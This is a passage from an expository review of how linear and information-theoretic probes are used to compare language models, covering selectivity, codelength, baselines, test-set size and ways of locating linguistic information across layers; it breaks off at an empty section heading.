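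Selectivity can differ between two representations even when part of speech is about equally accessible in both. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the word vectors, which makes word identity easier to read from it. Selectivity can also be lower for one model than for another because its vectors make words easier to recognize, even if part of speech is just as accessible. Selectivity is therefore a better guide to choosing a probe than to ranking models, and a paper that uses it for ranking should also report accuracy on both the linguistic task and the control task.

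*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still applies the method to part-of-speech tags, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. Belinkov noted that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to build them for other properties. One option is to identify a shortcut the probe could use and design the randomized labels around it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the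 real labels within each position. With the shuffled labels as the control, average selectivity, measured as a difference in area under the curve, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be simple. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$, which is the uncertainty about $T$ minus whatever uncertainty remains once $R$ is known:

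$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Nobody can compute the last term directly, because it depends on the true probabilities $p$. A probe supplies estimated probabilities $q$, and its average loss in bits, the cross-entropy, is always too high by the distance between the two:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

This distance can't be negative, so $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$ never exceeds the true information. A probe with lower loss on new data gives a closer estimate, so on this view one should use the best probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be penalized for memorizing, since learning words is a large part of knowing a language.

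The argument is sound, but it makes information a poor basis for comparing models. Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself, provided that no two words in context get identical vectors. This mild assumption should hold for most other models too, so with perfect probes they would all get the same score.

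Real probes are also far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, whose vectors ignore context, and kept the best of 50 networks for each estimate. In English, the uncertainty about part of speech was 3.61 bits per word. BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText's to 0.39. But BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In theory, its vectors can't contain less information than fastText's, because a word can be recovered from its BERT vector in context. The estimates in the other languages must therefore reflect how hard it was to train the probe on limited data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should define ease of extraction, which they didn't attempt.

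Control functions, proposed as a replacement for control tasks, randomize or simplify the representation and leave the labels unchanged. Comparing a contextual representation with fastText is an example, because fastText removes the context. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) showed in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that selecting probes by control tasks and by control functions is nearly equivalent in theory. If both methods use cross-entropy and the randomization is perfect, their errors in estimating $I(T;R)$, the mutual information between labels and representation, differ only by terms that don't depend on the representation.

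The evidence that the two criteria agree in practice is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each criterion, using accuracy for selectivity and cross-entropy for the other. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. A more natural conclusion is that none of these rankings agree much.

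The theory also requires control labels that are independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which the representation usually reveals. This problem affected *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked like the least selective probe, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the representations themselves helping with the control task.

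### Codelength and compression

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from vectors. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. A label to which a shared probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so it takes almost none when the probe is confident and correct, and many when the probe is confident and wrong.

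The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, however. In online coding, the two sides train it along the way. With $K$ possible labels, each label in the first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits, as if all were equally likely. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the blocks end at examples $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S = N$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total codelength is

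$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Compression is the cost without any probe divided by this codelength:

$$c = \frac{N \log_2 K}{L}$$

Encoding 10,000 binary labels without a probe takes 10,000 bits. The table shows how a hypothetical probe might reduce this number, with some blocks grouped together.

| Labels sent | Average cost per label | Total bits |
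|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 11 to 625 | 0.59 | 365 |
| 626 to 2,500 | 0.32 | 600 |
| 2,501 to 5,000 | 0.25 | 625 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 0.18 | 900 |

The codelength is 2,500 bits, so $c = 10{,}000 / 2{,}500 = 4$. If a probe trained on all the data needs 0.15 bits per label, encoding the labels with that probe takes 1,500 bits, and the other 1,000 come from learning to predict them. A second model's probe could reach the same final accuracy but have a longer codelength because it needed more examples to get there.

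Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a large network as the probe. On ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to encode and the real ones 173,000. They repeated the test with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but codelength was shorter for the real ones in all ten. A second method, which measures the size of the probe directly, gave similar results but requires a special kind of network.

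Compression rises with the number of examples, because later labels take fewer bits to encode, so every model needs the same examples in the same blocks. It also depends on label balance. If 78% of two-way labels are "no", a probe that ignores the vectors and learns only this frequency reaches a compression of about 1.3. Scores are therefore comparable between models on one dataset, but not between tasks. Compression still depends on the choice of probe, and it can rank two models differently from F1, as it did for BERT and XLNet.

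### Untrained baselines and memorized test items

An untrained baseline shows how much of a score comes from pretraining. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. The scores below are for the first layer above the word vectors.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Compression, trained | Compression, untrained | Compression, word vectors only |
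|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 58.8 | 38.5 | 24.5 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 15.6 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Relation in meaning | 75.2 | 69.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

On part of speech, the trained and random networks differ by only 2.1 points in accuracy, while compression is about 1.5 times as high for the trained network. The accuracy gap is a little more informative than it looks, since the trained network makes about half as many errors (2.2% against 4.3%). Random layers also help more than one might expect, because they mix in information from neighbouring words. This mixing alone raises compression on part of speech from 24.5 to 38.5.

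In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) attribute such similar accuracies to the test data. They examined 17 datasets and counted the test items that a probe could answer from memory, because the same word or phrase occurred in training with only one label. These made up 98% of the test items for part of speech in OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, but 3% for a dataset of semantic relations.

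They then removed these items and retested BERT, RoBERTa and untrained versions of both. In 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy fell further for the untrained models. In chunking, for example, a linear probe lost 12% of its accuracy on BERT and 25% on untrained BERT. Four of the six exceptions were datasets with few memorizable items to remove. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that an ordinary linear probe can separate trained from untrained models once memorizable items are removed, so codelength isn't strictly necessary.

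That seems right for this purpose, though it doesn't make codelength wrong. In OntoNotes, the filtered test keeps only about 4,100 of 212,000 items, mostly words that were new or had several labels in training. Accuracy on those words is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary text, so it makes sense to report both scores. The two studies also used different baselines. Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomized the whole model, including the word vectors, which makes their baseline easier to beat.

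### How many examples a comparison needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured how often a comparison of two models would reach statistical significance with test sets of different sizes. They aimed for a power of 0.8, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. When they compared multilingual BERT with averaged GloVe vectors on verb tense, 1,024 test sentences were too few and 4,096 were enough, with training sets four times as large as the test sets. The two differed by about three points in the largest sample. Detecting a 13-point gap between BERT and a version damaged by training on scrambled text took only 256 test sentences.

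They used McNemar's test, which considers only the items that one probe gets right and the other wrong. If such items make up a share $d$ of the test set and the gap in accuracy is $g$, a standard approximation for the number of test items at a power of 0.8 is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{g^2}$$

If two probes score 96% and 95%, and exactly one of them is right on 5% of words, detecting the difference takes about 3,900 test words. Halving the gap between the scores quadruples that number. The true number is somewhat higher because words from the same sentence aren't independent. Adding test data also doesn't remove the variation between pretraining seeds.

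Zhu and colleagues also propose using a bound from learning theory to estimate the training data needed from a small pilot study, but the estimates are too unstable for planning. For BERT and GloVe, they ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million examples depending on the pilot, when about 16,000 were enough. It is probably more useful to draw repeated samples from the pilot's test results and count how often the difference is significant. Sometimes there is no difference to detect. On detecting swapped words, a linear probe and a small network on BERT were still indistinguishable with 16,384 test sentences.

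### Whether a ranking survives new data

Most probing studies take their training and test examples from the same corpus. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested how probes perform on a corpus they weren't trained on. They probed seven models for the proficiency of language learners, using 6,049 texts from nine corpora in seven languages. They compared holding out a random fifth of the texts with holding out a whole corpus and training on the remaining eight.

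The score measures agreement with the human ratings, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large errors count more than small ones. Averaged over all probes, it fell from 0.587 to 0.379, though the results per model average 0.359, so the drop may be slightly larger. A baseline that used only the lengths of texts, sentences and words fell less, from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes lost most of their advantage over it.

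| Model | Best layer, same corpora | Best layer, new corpus | All layers, same corpora | All layers, new corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.712 | 0.453 | 0.643 | 0.352 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.705 | 0.452 | 0.661 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.684 | 0.427 | 0.626 | 0.384 |
| E5-Large | 0.649 | 0.481 | 0.601 | 0.420 |
| Llama 8B | 0.635 | 0.427 | 0.572 | 0.360 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.625 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.317 |
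| Gemma 0.3B | 0.580 | 0.404 | 0.475 | 0.311 |

The ranking held only partly. When the models are ranked by their best layer, E5-Large moved from fourth to first, and the others kept roughly their old order. When they are ranked by their average over all layers, Qwen3 8B dropped from second to fifth, and the smallest Qwen3 overtook both larger ones. Mistral and Gemma stayed at the bottom of both rankings. Many of the gaps are small, and Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan say that the results on new corpora fluctuate too much between layers to name a best model.

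Some of the drop may come from differences in how people assigned the proficiency levels in each corpus. One corpus used the course a student was attending, and another used judges' comparisons of pairs of essays. Even a probe that measured proficiency perfectly would score lower when the meaning of the labels changed. But this can't explain why E5-Large overtook the Qwen3 models, since all seven models were tested on the same labels. Part-of-speech tags are more standardized, so rankings based on them may well be more stable.

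### What to fix before comparing models

**Probe family.** A linear probe is the best default because it memorizes less than a nonlinear one and its results vary little between runs. Repeating the comparison with a small network of ten to fifty hidden units shows whether the ranking of models depends on the probe. If it does, the paper should report both rankings.

Giving every model the same learning rate and weight decay can favor models that work well with those settings. Trying the same number of settings for each model and picking the best on validation data is fairer. Zhou and Srikumar did this by cross-validation, then averaged ten runs of each classifier.

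**Input width and scale.** A researcher can remove differences in scale by rescaling each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the probe's training data. To equalize width, they can project all vectors to the narrowest model's width, for example with principal component analysis. The projection may discard relevant information, so they also need to score a probe trained on the full vectors.

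Each model needs its own untrained version as a baseline, with the same width and vocabulary. The paper should state whether the baseline's word vectors are also random. Always guessing the most common label gives a useful minimum score for comparison.

**Test sets.** The researcher should choose three test sets before seeing any results: an ordinary one, a subset without memorizable items, and a corpus from another source whose labels mean the same thing. A pilot study can help determine how large they should be.

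## Comparing layers across models

Even after a researcher has chosen the probe, baseline and metric, probing gives a separate score for each layer. BERT base has 13 scores and Llama 3.1 8B has 33, counting the vectors that enter the first layer. To compare the two models, the researcher has to summarize each list of scores, and the depth at which a property appears can depend on the summary used.

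### Four ways to locate a property

Suppose two small models, A and B, get the following compression scores on the same task. (Compression is the factor by which the probe shortens the encoded labels.)

| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Best layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.82 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2.18 |

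The simplest summary is the best layer, which is 1 in model A and 3 in model B. It depends only on which score is highest, so when a profile is nearly flat, a tiny difference decides the result. Comparing models by their best layer's score also favors models with many layers, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If all layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 12 layers would score 0.8 points too high on average, and the best of 48 would score 1.1 points too high. Neighboring layers tend to have similar errors, so the real effect is smaller. Choosing the layer on validation data and reporting its score on test data avoids this bias.

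The centre of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by the score $c_l$ at each layer:

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{l=0}^{L} l\,c_l}{\sum_{l=0}^{L} c_l}$$

The centre is $(6 + 8 + 9 + 8)/17 = 1.82$ for model A and $(3 + 8 + 18 + 8)/17 = 2.18$ for model B. The peaks are two layers apart, but the centres differ by only about a third of a layer because the low scores pull both toward 2, the centre of a flat profile. Subtracting the layer 0 score from every layer first gives 1.57 and 2.43. A centre is therefore only meaningful when compared with the value for a flat profile, and a paper should state whether it subtracted a baseline.

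A third option is to measure how much each layer gains over the previous one. In model A, the entire rise happens at layer 1. In model B, a quarter of the rise happens at layer 1, a quarter at layer 2, and half at layer 3.

The fourth method doesn't use the profile at all. The researcher trains a single probe on a weighted sum of all layers,

$$m = \sum_{l=0}^{L} s_l\,h_l$$

where $h_l$ is the vector at layer $l$. The mixing weights $s_l$ are positive, add up to 1 and change during training along with the probe. A large weight is then taken as a sign that the layer contains a lot of relevant information.

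### Where a property peaks and where it first appears

A layer can score well just because it passes on information from earlier layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore measured what each layer adds. They trained one probe on the vectors of layers $i$ and $i-1$ together and another on layer $i-1$ alone, and subtracted the accuracies:

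$$\text{gain}_i = \mathrm{Acc}([h_i; h_{i-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_{i-1})$$

They then set negative gains to zero and divided each gain by the total, so that the layers' shares add up to 1. Subtracting the accuracy of one layer from that of the next gave similar results.

They applied this to seven BERT base models, each for a different language, using labels from 1,000 sentences per language. The first two tasks were to find a word's part of speech, one for words that have their most frequent tag and the other for words with a less common one. "Book" in "Guests book rooms in Sandhamn" would probably belong to the second group, since it is more often a noun. The other two were to find the word that a given word depends on grammatically (its parent) and the parent's own parent (its grandparent). The table shows averages over the seven models.

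| Task | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest gain | Share of the gain in layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Less usual tag | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Less usual tags appear deeper in the model than frequent ones going by the highest accuracy, but earlier going by the largest gain. Both can be true because layer 1 is the first place where a word's vector can include information from its neighbours, which is needed to tag a word like "book". The next few layers add smaller gains until accuracy peaks near the middle. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features that help most with these tasks are surprisingly shallow.

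The gain measure works best when information builds up steadily. A transformer's residual connections carry each layer's input past it unchanged, so information can in effect skip a layer. If information became harder to read at one layer and easier again at the next, the measure could count it twice.

The results also varied widely across the seven models, although all are 12-layer BERT models. Accuracy on less usual tags peaked at layer 4 in one model and layer 11 in another, and layer 1's share of the gain for the most frequent tags ranged from 0 to 44%. The models differ in language, training text and some training details. Kunz and Kuhlmann don't try to explain the variation by language, because seven models are too few.

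### How scale distorts mixing weights

Fayyaz and colleagues showed that mixing weights, which many studies have used to locate information, can be misleading. A layer's contribution to the sum depends on both its weight and the length (or norm) of its vectors. Suppose two layers are equally useful, but the vectors of the first are a tenth as long. To contribute equally, the first layer needs a weight of 0.91 and the second 0.09. The first layer then looks ten times as important, although its larger weight only makes up for its shorter vectors.

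Something like this probably happened with XLNet. In 2020, Toshniwal and colleagues concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embedding layer (layer 0, before any context) for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues measured vector lengths for 500 tokens and found that XLNet's embedding vectors were far shorter than those of its other layers, while BERT's vectors were similar in length across layers. When they probed each layer separately for coreference, XLNet's embedding layer had the lowest compression of any layer, 2.65, compared with 3.97 at the best layer.

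Rescaling the vectors before mixing them fixes this problem, and Fayyaz and colleagues include such a version in their appendix. But mixing weights still only reflect how useful a layer is in combination with the others. If two neighbouring layers contain the same information, the probe can put the weight on either. Probing each layer separately avoids both problems.

The scale of activations also differs between newer models. Li and Subramani found values as large as 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, but no larger than about 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a few principal components accounted for over 90% of the variance. Researchers who use principal component analysis to give all models vectors of the same width may therefore keep mostly the extreme values and discard the grammatical information, unless they standardize each coordinate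 first.

### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA layer by layer

Fayyaz and colleagues measured compression at every layer of the 12-layer base versions of the three models. The five tasks were grammatical relations, named entities, semantic roles (such as who did something and why), coreference, and the relation in meaning between two phrases. In all three models, compression started low, peaked at an intermediate layer and fell toward the last layer.

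The published scores for each layer give these centres of gravity, with the best layer in brackets. If every layer scored the same, the centre would be 6.

| Task | XLNet | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 6.11 (6) | 6.52 (8) | 6.70 (8) |
| Named entities | 6.02 (4) | 6.55 (9) | 6.36 (6) |
| Semantic roles | 5.98 (4) | 6.32 (7) | 6.36 (7) |
| Coreference | 6.14 (9) | 6.53 (9) | 6.82 (10) |
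| Relations in meaning | 6.42 (10) | 6.62 (9) | 6.65 (8) |

Fayyaz and colleagues claim that information sits earlier in XLNet than in BERT, and this holds on all five tasks, with centres 0.2 to 0.5 layers earlier. Their claim that it sits deeper in ELECTRA is less well supported, since ELECTRA's centre is clearly later than BERT's on only two tasks, about the same on two others and earlier on named entities. Subtracting the layer 0 score widens most of the gaps but doesn't change the order of the models on any task. For grammatical relations, the centres become 6.2 for XLNet, 7.0 for BERT and 7.4 for ELECTRA.

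For relations in meaning, ordering the models by best layer gives the reverse of ordering them by centre. XLNet's compression varies only between 2.89 and 2.97 from layer 6 to layer 10, so its best layer is not very informative.

XLNet's centre is earlier because its compression rises faster than BERT's and falls further by the last layer. For grammatical relations, compression at layer 3 is 13.18 in XLNet and 10.75 in BERT, and by the last layer it is 7.26 in XLNet and 11.06 in BERT. The largest gain comes at layer 1 in all three models, but it accounts for 48% of the total rise in XLNet, 30% in ELECTRA and 26% in BERT.

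The next table compares the overall scores.

| Task | BERT, F1 | XLNet, F1 | ELECTRA, F1 | BERT, compression | XLNet, compression | ELECTRA, compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 94.18 | 93.93 | 94.77 | 15.25 | 14.13 | 16.15 |
| Named entities | 95.61 | 95.51 | 96.07 | 16.87 | 15.46 | 16.88 |
| Semantic roles | 90.91 | 90.56 | 91.69 | 13.94 | 13.32 | 14.44 |
| Coreference | 91.17 | 91.34 | 92.94 | 4.58 | 3.97 | 5.88 |
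| Relations in meaning | 80.63 | 82.07 | 82.41 | 3.04 | 2.97 | 3.37 |

ELECTRA ranks first on all five tasks in both compression and F1, though its lead in compression on named entities is very small. BERT has higher compression than XLNet on all five tasks, but XLNet has higher F1 on coreference and semantic relations. The coreference gap is only 0.17 F1 points and could be noise.

For relations in meaning, XLNet has higher compression than BERT at ten of the 13 layers, and BERT is ahead only at layers 8, 9 and 12. XLNet's lead at most layers may help explain its F1 score, because the F1 probe draws on a mix of all layers.

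Comparing both models at one fixed layer would be even less reliable because, on all five tasks, XLNet has higher compression than BERT at layer 4 but lower compression at layer 12.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and probed them again. The centres usually moved to earlier layers because the last layers lost much of their linguistic information. For grammatical relations, XLNet's centre moved by 0.34 layers, ELECTRA's by 0.15 and BERT's by 0.11. Compression at XLNet's last layer dropped from 7.26 to 3.08.

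They also checked which of 5,000 sentences had similar vectors before and after fine-tuning. XLNet changed drastically, while BERT and ELECTRA changed mainly in their top layers. The extra change seems to have helped, because XLNet's last layers were no better than BERT's at MNLI before fine-tuning but were better afterwards.

Layer comparisons should not mix fine-tuned models with models that have only been pretrained. This also applies to chat models, which developers usually release alongside a base version that has not been fine-tuned.

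### Why the objective may not be the cause

Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that the pretraining objective explains the differences. BERT and XLNet have to output the original tokens, so their last layers may turn contextual vectors back into something closer to individual words, losing linguistic information. ELECTRA only has to predict whether each token fits its context, so this information could stay useful through its last layer.

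This explanation fits some of the results. At the last layer, ELECTRA has the highest compression for grammatical relations (13.62), but BERT has the highest for named entities (15.64 against ELECTRA's 14.10). It also doesn't explain the most consistent finding, the gap between XLNet and BERT, since both models restore tokens. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the objective matters and describe permuted prediction as the harder task, but they don't test whether difficulty moves the centre.

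Comparing three released models can't isolate the effect of the pretraining objective. XLNet also differs from BERT in its network design and vocabulary, was pretrained on more text, and skips BERT's second training task of judging whether two sentences belong together. Each model comes from a single training run. Since the peaks of the seven BERT models were up to seven layers apart, a shift of a few layers is weak evidence for an effect of the objective.

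### Middle layers in newer models

Researchers studying newer models have mostly looked for the layer that is most useful for practical tasks. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks that use text vectors, such as classifying and clustering texts. The models included BERT, Llama 3, Pythia (a family trained on next-token prediction) and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. On nearly every task, an earlier layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

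Skean and colleagues also measured entropy, which is low when a text's vectors vary in only a few directions. Entropy dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers but stayed high in BERT's. They attribute the drop to next-token prediction and cite image models as further evidence. A model trained to predict the next patch of an image showed the same drop and did best in its middle layers, while four models trained in other ways kept improving up to the last layer.

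Other results make this explanation less convincing. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 are also trained on next-token prediction, yet Li and Subramani found no sharp collapse in them, only a gradual decline in the number of directions their vectors use. (They measured variation across a whole dataset, which isn't quite the same thing.)

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed eight points in each layer, whereas most studies probe only the layer's final output. A layer in a modern transformer typically normalizes its input, applies attention, adds the result to the input, normalizes again, applies a small network and adds that result too. They trained over 144,000 linear probes on 15 image models and nine language models.

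The table shows average accuracy for the language models. "Normalized" means the vectors just after the second normalization, and "60%" means the layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Model | Output of last layer | Output at 60% | Normalized at 60% | Best point anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
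| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

The second normalization was the best probing point in eight of the nine models, at a depth of about 70% in Qwen3 and about 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The output of a layer, which is the usual probing point, was never the best. Probing the output of the best layer achieved only 39% of the possible improvement over the last layer, on average, while probing the normalized vectors at 60% depth achieved 86% without any search. Part of this advantage may come from the rescaling, which can make a linear probe easier to train.

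The probing point also affects how the models compare. At the output of the last layer, Qwen3 8B scores 1.3 points below Llama 3 3B and 1.5 below Gemma 3 1B. With normalized vectors at 60% depth, all three score 61.1, so comparing last layers would underrate Qwen3.

The 24 tasks are text classification in 31 languages, for example by sentiment or news topic, so these results don't directly concern grammar. The probe gets one average vector per text, which removes most information about word order, and the best layer for recognizing a topic may be a poor one for finding the subject of a verb. The scores in the "best point" column are slightly too high because the point was chosen using test results.

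### Where newer models represent grammar

Graichen and colleagues also found that the 56 relevant studies they reviewed most often place grammar in the middle layers. They caution that researchers separate "middle" from "upper" layers differently, and that most describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers but not absent elsewhere.

In newer models, grammatical information often seems to be spread over nearly all layers. Li and Subramani found this for inflection, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports something similar for part of speech. The paper breaks a model's vectors into many simple features and uses a small selection of them to classify words by part of speech. F1 rose only from 0.77 in an early layer to 0.81 in a late one.

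Results for clause structure are similar. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) covers 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. The predicted difference between clauses with a tensed verb and the simplest type of clause appeared at most layers in every model, with a median of 94% of layers and a low of 63% in Gemma 3 1B. A subtler difference, involving infinitives, was weaker and appeared at fewer layers. The number of layers at which a property appears may therefore depend partly on how easy it is to detect.

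Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, without training a probe. They built about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They then measured whether pairs whose first sentences were close together also had second sentences that were close together, using a score that is 0 for random pairs and 1 for a perfect match.

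For syntax, the score was above 0.7 at every layer when the last six token vectors were kept separate, and above 0.4 when they were averaged. For pairs of paraphrases, the score was low in the early layers, high in the central ones and lower again at the last. Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B showed broadly the same contrast, but the paraphrase score peaked much earlier in Gemma. A pattern that holds in all three models can therefore peak at different depths.

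Models can differ more on harder constructions. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where John would leave, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary would. In Qwen3 models, probe accuracy stayed high up to the final layers. The best probe scored 100% on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 14B but only 60% on the base version of Gemma 4 E4B, where guessing would give 50%.

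The test had only 48 sentences in three languages, and each score is the highest over all layers and several ways of combining word vectors. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scores optimistic. The gap between 60% and 100% is probably too large to be noise, but 48 sentences are too few to locate a peak precisely.

### Comparing models of different depth

The usual way to compare a 12-layer model with a 32-layer one is by relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers:

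$$d = \frac{l}{L}$$

A relative depth of 60% corresponds to layer 7 in a 12-layer model and layer 19 in a 32-layer one, after rounding. Researchers can also divide a centre of gravity by the number of layers, $L$. To average the profiles of several models, they can interpolate each profile at fixed relative depths, such as every 10%. One layer is about 8% of the depth of a 12-layer model but 3% of a 32-layer one, so a 5% difference in depth may be too small to detect in the 12-layer model.

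Relative depth works best for comparing layers within a model family. In BERT base and BERT large, the best layers were at roughly the same relative depth. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Xu, 2025) identifies the two points in each model where vectors, probe scores and attention patterns change most from one layer to the next. In four Llama models with 32 to 80 layers, the first point was at 31 to 41% of the depth and the second at 69 to 81%. But in four Qwen models, the first ranged from 5 to 25% and the second from 23 to 86%.

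This suggests that relative depth may be more useful for some model families than for others, but the evidence is weak. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled data, the confidence intervals in seven of the eight models covered more than half the layers. For Llama 2 7B, they spanned 22 of 32.

There is better evidence that comparing layers by relative depth can fail between model families. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, used structural probes on five models. A structural probe learns to transform a model's word vectors so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntactic tree. The researcher then rebuilds the tree by connecting words whose transformed vectors are close, and counts how many connections are correct.

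Probes worked best about two-thirds of the way through BERT, ModernBERT and GPT-2, slightly deeper in DeBERTa-v3, and less than a third of the way through GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. GPT-2 and GPT-J both predict the next token, so the objective can't explain the difference between them. The best layer was around layer 8 in both, but GPT-2 has 12 layers and GPT-J has 28.

One possible reason is that building up a syntactic tree takes a fixed number of layers, regardless of the model's total depth. If a property needs four layers to become readable, it appears at 33% of the depth in a 12-layer model and at 10% in a 40-layer one. Comparing only relative depth would suggest that the 40-layer model represents it earlier. But GPT-J is also much larger than GPT-2 and runs attention and the feed-forward network in parallel, so comparing these two models can't confirm the explanation.

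Other findings from the same study were much more consistent across models. In all five models, the probes recovered fewer connections the further apart the two words were, with a steep drop over the first few words and little change after that. Vigneaux and colleagues compared the models at each one's best layer, so they didn't have to decide which layers correspond.

That is a good approach for comparing how well models represent something. To compare where they represent it, it makes sense to plot the profiles by both layer number and relative depth. If one model peaks earlier than another in both plots, the difference doesn't depend on how the layers are counted. If the order changes, as it might for GPT-2 and GPT-J, the paper should give the layer number and relative depth of each peak instead of calling one model's peak earlier. Either way, it should publish the score at every layer,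 because readers can't recalculate a centre of gravity or check for a flat peak from the best layer alone.

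## Testing the effect of the pretraining objective

The last layer of a language model has to produce what the pretraining objective requires. A next-token model uses the final vector for "book" in "Guests book rooms in Sandhamn" to predict "rooms". Information that "book" is a verb helps with that prediction, but training doesn't reward keeping the word itself recognizable. In a masked model, the final vector at the same position has to identify "book". The objective should therefore affect which information is still present in the last layers. It is harder to predict whether the objective also affects how well a probe does at the layer where it does best, and researchers who have tested this disagree.

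### What each layer keeps

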